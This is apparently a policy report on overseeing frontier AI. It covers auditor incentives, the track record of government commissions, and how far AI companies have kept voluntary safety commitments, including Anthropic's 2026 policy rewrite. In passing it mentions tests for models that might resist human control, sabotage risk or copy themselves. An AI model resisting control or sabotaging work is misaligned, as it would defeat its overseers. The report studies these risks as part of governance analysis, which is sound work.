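All these designs need a way to pay outside checkers. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. Avani Desai, whose own firm sells AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors.

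Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report that loses the client costs the auditor $10 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of coming to light, the penalty for it must exceed $200 million to outweigh that loss, and few audit firms could pay that much. If a public body re-examines enough audits to raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough.

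A simpler remedy is to let someone other than the company choose the auditor. The companies would pay into a common fund, so an auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report. Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation, in which no industry money funds the work of defining "safe". Companies would still pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations.

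Apart from money, another problem is that an auditor may hope to work for the laboratory one day. The pool of experts is small, and the Carnegie report discloses that two of its contributors, a writer and an adviser, have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators. These would help, but evaluators would probably still earn less than they could at the laboratories.

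### Six firms and their rules

If the accord's six signatories form a self-regulatory organisation, they may write rules that suit themselves. Nguyen expects that, left to themselves, the companies would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in dangerous fields and how controllable it is, but would neglect matters such as leaks of personal information. FINRA has thousands of members, so it depends little on any single broker. A body with six equal contributors would lose a sixth of its budget if one left, so each could influence it by threatening to leave.

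Nguyen proposes admitting other members, such as banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. Ayres and Braithwaite would likewise have public interest groups help negotiate and monitor company rules, so that someone is watching if a regulator grows too friendly with an industry. But advisers can't stop six companies from adopting a weak standard. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry ones, and the accounting board's members had to give up their firms. An AI body would need at least one of these protections, as well as multi-year funding commitments that no company can withdraw in protest.

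### A sanction that nobody uses

A combination depends on a heavy sanction, which critics can also say the government will never use. Ayres and Braithwaite don't consider disuse a defect in itself, because a sanction works if companies believe in it, and the Australian agencies with the greatest powers seldom had to exercise them. But companies can easily lose that belief. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called the agency "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation, which probably weakened its position in its next negotiation. Losing a court case can also damage a regulator's credibility, so a new AI regulator should choose its first case carefully and make sure it wins.

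Trump's promise not to support restrictions on AI currently makes an American threat to regulate hard to believe. Congress could make the threat more credible by removing officials' discretion. A statute could, for example, make the 30-day review compulsory on a fixed date, or as soon as a developer releases a model without submitting it. Ayres and Braithwaite liken automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that it will not retreat. The drawback is that the duty would take effect even if the tests turned out to be useless. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the regulator postpone the date once, for a few months, if it publishes its reasons.

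## Do commissions lead to action?

The case for studying first assumes that somebody will act on the study, which many people in Washington doubt. When John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis in 2008, Barack Obama called the idea "Washington-speak for 'we'll get back to you later'", though he appointed several commissions himself as president, according to KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010). Researchers who have traced what governments did with commissions' advice report success rates from about a tenth to about a half. The rates vary mainly because the researchers define success differently.

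### What the counts show

Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) is the most thorough American study. Tama, a political scientist at American University, gathered data on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary panels that included at least one private citizen and had no power beyond giving advice.

*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book, describes how its author measured commissions' influence. He checked whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 panel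 on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Commissions had more influence when a disaster or scandal had prompted them, when the executive branch rather than Congress had created them, and when their mandate was narrow. A president can appoint a panel quickly, so its report is more likely to come out while the public still wants change. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree. Tama thinks technical expertise matters less than the political credibility a panel earns when respected people from both parties sign its report.

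The ratings are rough. Some rest on only two interviews, and the median number of interviews is six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, worked for a 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies, which scored 2.78. He points out that a terrorism panel in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. Johnson has a stake in his panel's reputation, but the comparison suggests that small differences in score mean little. Tama also counts a reform as a success once the government adopts it, whether or not it works.

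In *9/11*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) applied a stricter test by checking which of 340 recommendations for reforming American intelligence were carried out before the September 11 attacks. A dozen studies had made the recommendations between 1991 and 2001. No one acted on 268 of them (79%). Agencies fully implemented 35, most of which called only for more study.

Zegart's results and Tama's are compatible. If a commission makes 30 recommendations and the government adopts only the three most important, Tama would call it influential and Zegart would record a 10% success rate. The decade Zegart studied also had no crisis big enough to force intelligence reform until its last months, so Tama's theory would predict poor results for it.

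The recorded results of British public inquiries look just as poor, but they may understate how much was done. These inquiries are independent investigations, usually led by a judge, into disasters and failures of the state. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, cites an analysis of 29 inquiries since 1994 which found that public bodies had adopted just 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations. The 302 is a minimum because the lawyers who compiled the underlying table of health service inquiries marked a recommendation as implemented only if they could find public evidence (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2024). They left the entry blank if the government had rejected the recommendation, the evidence was thin or the work was unfinished.

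| Study | What it covered | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanin (1975) | 99 American commissions | The government acted on an important recommendation | About half of the commissions |
| Tama | 51 national security commissions, 1981–2006 | Influence on policy, as rated by insiders | Median of 2.95 out of 5 |
| Zegart | 340 intelligence recommendations, 1991–2001 | Agencies fully carried out the recommendation | 10% |
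| Thirlwall Inquiry | Over 1,400 British recommendations | Public evidence of implementation | About 21%, at least |

Britain's record of acting on inquiries is hard to improve partly because Parliament rarely follows up on them. Shepheard's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* counted 68 inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had given dedicated follow-up to only six. Inquiries can also take so long that the ministers who receive a report are often not the ones who wanted it. During the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers, and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state. Some inquiries have still led to major changes, such as strict gun control after the Dunblane school shooting and safer oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire.

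### Why governments appoint them

We can't tell from these figures how much a commission changes by itself, because governments don't appoint commissions at random. Suppose Congress passes reforms after 60% of disasters and in 10% of quiet periods, and commissions make no difference to either rate. A researcher who compared commissions formed after disasters with those formed in quiet periods would still find success rates of 60% and 10%. Tama's statistics can't rule out the possibility that commissions make no difference, because his data contain no disasters without a commission.

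Tama's case studies give better evidence. In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman to examine why intelligence agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Bush mainly wanted to relieve political pressure before an election. The commission made 74 proposals, and a White House adviser then met agency heads repeatedly to press them to comply. The FBI had to create a national security branch, which its director had opposed. Officials at the FBI and the Justice Department told Tama that the changes would not have happened without the commission, and the FBI had no reason to exaggerate the influence of a panel that had overruled it.

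Selection also works in the other direction, since leaders often appoint a commission because they do not want to act. Zegart told NPR, in a story republished by KPBS, that commissions are "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but have "tremendous political value". Her article *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004) describes presidents' motives more favorably. Presidents create some commissions to win public attention for their plans, some to bring officials information they lack, and some to build agreement among groups the president needs.

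The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) describes the less flattering motive for creating a commission as blame avoidance. Legislators can take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, and can blame the commission if its advice is unpopular. This does them little political harm. In four survey experiments, the political scientist Andrew Reeves found no significant difference in public approval between a president who acted directly and one who handed the matter to a commission.

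Low average success rates therefore count many commissions that were never meant to succeed. These averages are weak evidence against a commission whose sponsors intend to legislate, but they are a good reason to ask whether its sponsors intend to.

### Three Mile Island, Warnock and 9/11

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and told it to find the causes and recommend improvements. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony, and the commission reported in six months. Carter refused to put the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under a single administrator, but a 1980 reorganisation plan gave the agency's chairman more authority. By the end of that year the NRC had issued new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry had founded a self-policing body.

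The Kemeny Commission doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC was running its own investigations at the same time. Most of the commission's advice also needed no new law because a regulator with broad powers already existed, an advantage that an American commission on AI would lack.

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the British government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what policies and safeguards the new techniques required. The Warnock Committee reported in July 1984, proposing a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days old. Some members dissented, including some who opposed any embryo research.

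Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985 but took until November 1990 to pass the main statute, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. The new regulator began work in 1991. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the committee's approach. Parliament also came close to banning embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to do so, which failed only because it ran out of time.

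Warnock is probably the best precedent for people who want a commission to design a regulator for a new technology. Its 14-day limit gave both sides something definite to argue about, and the law has lasted. But the timing is discouraging, because if an AI commission reported in July 2027 and Congress took as long as Parliament did, the law wouldn't pass until late 2033. Britain could tolerate the delay because a voluntary body covered a small profession whose members largely accepted the limit.

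The 9/11 Commission's report led to action much faster. Congress created the commission in November 2002 to investigate the attacks and recommend ways to prevent others, and it reported in July 2004. By that December, its main proposals, a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre, were law. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had at first opposed the changes, but public support overcame their opposition, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011).

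The 9/11 Commission was a congressional commission with a broad mandate, so two of Tama's three predictors counted against it. It made up for them with hard work and discipline. An earlier inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees had split along party lines (Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*), but the commission's five Republicans and five Democrats, none of whom held public office, agreed on every recommendation. They kept lobbying after the report came out. Thomas Kean, the chairman, told the press that earlier studies of terrorism "were ignored" and that the commission would not let this happen again (Los Angeles Times' *Panel Isn't Going Away*).

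Even so, Congress gave the new director less power over budgets and staff than the commission wanted. The former commissioners issued a report card in late 2005 that gave the government 12 Ds and five Fs.

One of the ignored studies later influenced legislation. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration paid little attention. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with about 180,000 employees. A commission that reports in a quiet period can leave a plan ready for a crisis, though for AI this helps only if society can recover from the crisis.

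### Commissions on AI

New York City's experience is a warning that a commission can take the place of a binding rule. In 2017 James Vacca, a member of the city council, proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of the automated systems they used to make decisions about people, for instance in policing or school admissions. The council replaced this requirement with a task force to recommend how the city should handle such systems. Mayor Bill de Blasio convened it in May 2018.

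The task force replaced an enforceable rule that would have produced the evidence it needed, but the law gave it no power to demand information. In April 2019, almost a year into the work, members Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas complained to the council that the city had not told them which systems it was using. The final report appeared in November 2019 and recommended general principles and a central office. De Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer the same day. In 2022, a city law finally required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which would have given the task force the information it needed at the start.

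The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did much better. Congress created it in August 2018 to advise on AI for defence and American competitiveness, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commission sent Congress recommendations in batches instead of waiting for its final report of March 2021, and it supplied draft legislative text. Congress put several early proposals into the defence bill for 2021, including one that made the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defence. It did not adopt others, such as a civilian academy to train digital specialists for government.

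This success is limited evidence that a commission can bring about safety rules. The commission largely advised the government to spend more and move faster in competition with China, which many legislators already wanted to do. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, and its main proposals did not threaten their companies' business. A commission that recommended blocking dangerous models would meet much more resistance.

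The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cybersecurity commission from the same period, shows the value of finished drafts. No particular disaster prompted it, so by Tama's theory it should have struggled. But it drafted its proposals as bills, and four of its members were sitting legislators who could introduce them. Good Authority reports that a single defence bill enacted 25 of its recommendations.

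Sitting legislators can also bring partisan disputes into a commission. They held 12 of the 18 seats on Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt. Only 11 members approved its plan, short of the 14 needed to send it forward. Baird's AI commission would include the leaders of several congressional committees, which could make action more or less likely.

The House task force on AI, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up in February 2024, consisted entirely of legislators, 12 from each party. Its task was to explore how Congress could support American leadership in AI and guard against the technology's dangers. Ten months later it issued 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national security. No law on frontier models has followed. Johnson blames technological change and a lack of consensus. Tama found that journalists and lawmakers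 rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's proposals, so the absence of a central demand in the report probably contributed too. The task force's work may still have had a delayed effect, since its chairman, Jay Obernolte, went on to lead work on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

### How California got from a veto to a law

California moved faster. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and announced that leading AI experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop workable safeguards. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and published the final version in June. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of the vetoed bill, had already introduced SB 53 in January, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency and incident-reporting requirements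 that followed the experts' advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

The experts' advice reached two people who could act on it, Newsom and Wiener, though the experts wrote no bill and had no special access to the companies' files. Newsom had asked for the advice, so Wiener could treat the report as a guide to what the governor would sign, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on his own experts' findings. Tama describes the same effect in Washington, where a commission's proposal can become a focal point for agreement among politicians.

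Without the report, Wiener would surely have tried again, and Newsom might have signed a lighter bill. The group therefore probably sped up an agreement and shaped its content. It also narrowed the result, because experts without access to company evidence could more easily justify a duty to disclose than a power to forbid.

### A standing study body

Unlike commissions that dissolve after reporting, the *International AI Safety Report* continues to publish new editions. It grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments nominate members of its advisory panel. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them.

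The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate for it, but it has influenced policy indirectly. The California experts adopted its account of the evidence dilemma, and their report shaped SB 53, so the international report affected a state law within months. A standing body also avoids the House task force's problem of going out of date, because each edition can correct the last. However, its writers depend on what companies choose to disclose, and a government that doesn't have to respond to the report can wait for the next one.

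### What the productive commissions had

| Body | Time to report | Access to evidence | Who could act on the advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny Commission | 6 months | Could compel testimony | An existing regulator and the president | New safety requirements within about a year |
| Warnock Committee | 2 years | Relied on volunteers, but much of the science was public | Parliament | Main statute after 6 years |
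| 9/11 Commission | 20 months | Could compel testimony; saw classified files | Congress, under public pressure | Statute after 5 months |
| New York City task force | 18 months | Could not find out which systems the city used | Mayor and city council | Disclosure law after 2 years |
| National Security Commission on AI | About 2½ years | Saw classified material | Congress, through yearly defence bills | Parts of several laws |
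| House AI task force | 10 months | Relied on volunteers | House committees | No law on frontier models |
| California expert group | 9 months | Relied mostly on published research | A governor and a senator with a bill ready | SB 53 after 3 months |

These well-known cases are not a random sample, so they can suggest causes but not prove them. Access to information matters most when the people under study hold the evidence. Warnock's committee could learn about embryology from journals and willing witnesses. An AI commission would need the power to demand documents to find out how models behaved in unpublished tests and how often companies overruled their own safety staff.

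A deadline can keep a commission from dragging on, as British inquiries have, but it can't make up for missing evidence. New York's task force finished in 18 months and had little to say. Congress has given commissions deadlines ranging from under six months to more than three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. For AI, a short deadline with staged reports seems best, since the National Security Commission on AI got some of its advice into law before it finished.

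A commission that drafts legislation saves legislators work and has to settle questions that a general recommendation can leave open. "Government should oversee frontier models" could win unanimous support from people who disagree about which agency should do it, what it may demand and what happens to a company that refuses. A commission that has to write the clause will discover the disagreement before Congress does. It may then lose its unanimity, which is a drawback, but a unanimous report that hides the dispute leaves Congress to resolve it.

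### Making the government answer

Most commissions can't make anyone respond. Congress usually has no obligation even to reply, and a 2024 House of Lords press release, carried by Wired-Gov, criticised the fact that British ministers need not give reasons for rejecting an inquiry's recommendations. Some inquiries have found ways to make inaction embarrassing, though these create no legal duty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks institutions to publish their plans within six months and promises to remind those that don't, according to its *Inquiry Recommendations* page. Sir Brian Langstaff kept his inquiry into infected blood open after its final report to monitor the government's response.

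Congress created such a duty in the National Research Act of 1974. Two years earlier, newspapers had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Act set up a commission to recommend protections for people who take part in research, and told the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare how to deal with its advice:

1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the Secretary had to publish it and invite comments.
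2. Within 180 days of publication, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate.
3. If the answer was no, the Secretary had to publish the reasons. If it was yes, the Secretary had to act as quickly as was feasible.

The government could still refuse, but it had to respond within 240 days. The Act also suspended federally funded research on living human foetuses until the commission had made its recommendations. Scientists who wanted to resume work therefore had a reason to want a prompt report, and people who feared abuse had protection in the meantime.

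The department issued rules on foetal research in 1975, on prisoners in 1978 and on children in 1983. It also proposed rules for people in institutions for the mentally disabled, but never completed them. The deadline covered the decision but not the work that followed. Congress could close that gap by also setting a date for the final rule.

A similar clause would suit an AI commission. If the commission reported in July 2027, the Commerce Secretary would have to accept or reject each recommendation by about March 2028. But the Secretary could carry out only what existing law allows. The health department paid for much of the research it regulated and could attach conditions to the money. The Commerce Department has no comparable leverage over AI companies, which raise billions of dollars privately. The clause would therefore work for recommendations on government testing or purchasing but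 do little for a proposal to license models.

### The base-closure process

The process for closing military bases went further, because once the president accepted the commission's plan, it took effect unless Congress rejected it. By the 1980s many legislators agreed that the United States had too many bases, but each fought to save the ones at home. Congress therefore had the Defense Secretary propose a list, which an independent commission reviewed and could change. The president then accepted or rejected the commission's list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, Congress had 45 days to reject an accepted list as a whole. If it did nothing, the Pentagon had to start the closures within two years and finish within about six.

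Congress could reject the list only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Since the president had just approved the list, opponents would in practice have needed two-thirds of both houses. Members also could not trade votes to remove individual bases. The first four rounds, from 1988 to 1995, recommended closing 97 major bases, and by 2001 the military had completed its work on all 451 affected sites on schedule, at an estimated net saving of $16.7 billion (*Military Base Closures*).

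Tama left these commissions out of his data because they have formal power that advisory panels lack. In this report's terms, they fall between a study body and an enforceable rule.

The design worked because legislators shared a goal and disagreed about who should bear the cost. On AI they still disagree about the goal, so Congress is unlikely to let a commission decide by default whether to regulate. Congress could still use the process for a narrower job. If a law required dangerous models to pass safety tests, a commission could propose the full set of tests and thresholds every year, and the set would take effect unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. Companies would find it harder to lobby for individual exemptions, and Congress would not have to vote on technical details that change with each generation of models. A mistaken threshold would also take effect by default, so each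 set should expire when the next one is due.

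## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The argument for voluntary frameworks depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce. AI companies have been making such promises since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check their record. Broadly, the largest developers have kept most of the promises that demanded little of them. Anthropic made a much more demanding promise, to stop work on a model it could not make safe, and withdrew it in February 2026.

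### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave the Biden White House eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

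Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an external red-teaming programme. A company scored a point on an indicator if it had published enough evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

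The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which must be a mistake, because even if the other five companies had each met two indicators, the average would be only 21%.

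A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons not to. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

The method can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague promise, such as "protecting children". All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, though they would surely have done this anyway to sell the models.

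A low score is stronger evidence that a company didn't keep a commitment when the company had little reason to keep its compliance secret. The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems, which works only if outsiders know about the reward. The average score on this commitment was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models.

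The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore probably mattered less than being a large frontier developer with staff already working on safety. Some later signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights meant little to them.

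### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies' next set of promises was easier to check because it required them to publish a document and set a deadline. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

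METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of the companies' frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, it included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025 METR still listed the same 12. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gave the same number in March 2026.

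Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the Seoul pledge led to at most nine of the frameworks. The frameworks also vary in what they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the elements each one contains, and comparing those lists with the Seoul promises gives the following count.

| What the company promised in Seoul | Companies whose framework covers it, out of 20 |
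|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework | 12 |
| To set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| To say when it would halt deployment | 9 |
| To say when it would halt development | 8 |
| All of these | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Even this count is generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how good it was. For example, METR credits Elon Musk's xAI with having thresholds, although the company's framework describes them as ones it "may utilize".

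Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). They pledged to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on the results.

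### How the frameworks changed

A company can stay in compliance with its framework by revising it. In the second version of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a potential source of severe harm and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind instead broadened its framework in the third version, from September 2025, by adding thresholds for harmful manipulation and for models that might resist human control.

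Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and many others followed its design. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic must have a given set of safeguards in place if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The 2023 version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

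The early revisions were small, and Anthropic disclosed them in its version log (2026). In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It said these lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Both revisions made the policy easier to comply with.

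The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, was a much larger change. The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep acceptable | No such promise | Dropped |
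| Theft of weights by hostile states | Anthropic would protect against it once its models were capable enough | A recommendation for the whole industry | Weakened |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would make a written case that it had reduced the risks, once a model could replace a junior researcher | No case required; the threshold is now AI that doubles the pace of progress | Weakened |
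| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Dropped |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required, but Anthropic could lower them if rivals did not match them | Required whatever rivals do | Strengthened |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Strengthened |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar | New |

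Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets and not hard commitments.

The company justified the rewrite by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. In a statement relayed by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

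Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. The policy had always contained an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One critic replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

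The last conclusion goes too far, but the timing supports the critics, because Anthropic removed a requirement that it might soon have had to meet. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later its new policy removed that threshold and the duty to make a written case once a model reached it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, so it had not stopped examining the danger.

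Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. Anthropic also explains in its new reports why it decides to go ahead with a risky model, which no other developer does in a structured way. They worry mainly that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

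Later changes partly address the second worry. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also met some of its roadmap goals, one of them early. It aimed to build, by January 2027, a method of finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so in October 2026, though the company both set the goal and judged the result.

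### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has outside experts grade the companies twice a year. In its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, and that the index found companies reversing bans on military use and other red lines. The industry as a whole failed on existential threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

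Ratings of this kind cover more than promises, so a company can get a low grade for something it never said it would do. The institute also has strong views on what companies ought to do. The index is more useful for comparing companies, or tracking one company over time, than for deciding whether a company kept its commitments.

### The 2024 election pledges

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord promising to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed what the companies had reported about the accord's eight commitments. The companies had three chances to report: on the accord's website, in reply to a request from the Brennan Center, and in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee.

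The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half reported on the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, a company's report addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. Google described specific measures, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X, formerly Twitter, told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific action. The researchers took the companies' statements as true, so the results show how much companies reported and may overstate what they did.

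The difference in response rates fits the theory of the regulatory threat. A senator, who can hold hearings and write bills, got answers from about 23 companies, almost twice as many as a research institute did. But the requests came seven months apart, and some companies may have tired of answering.

No direct evidence shows that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. The accord may have helped, but nobody can tell, because it set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies.

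### What the commitments achieved

The commitments gave companies and governments a shared way of describing dangerous AI. Before 2023, no company had published a framework that tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Most leading Western developers now have, and their frameworks tend to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since based legal duties on these frameworks.

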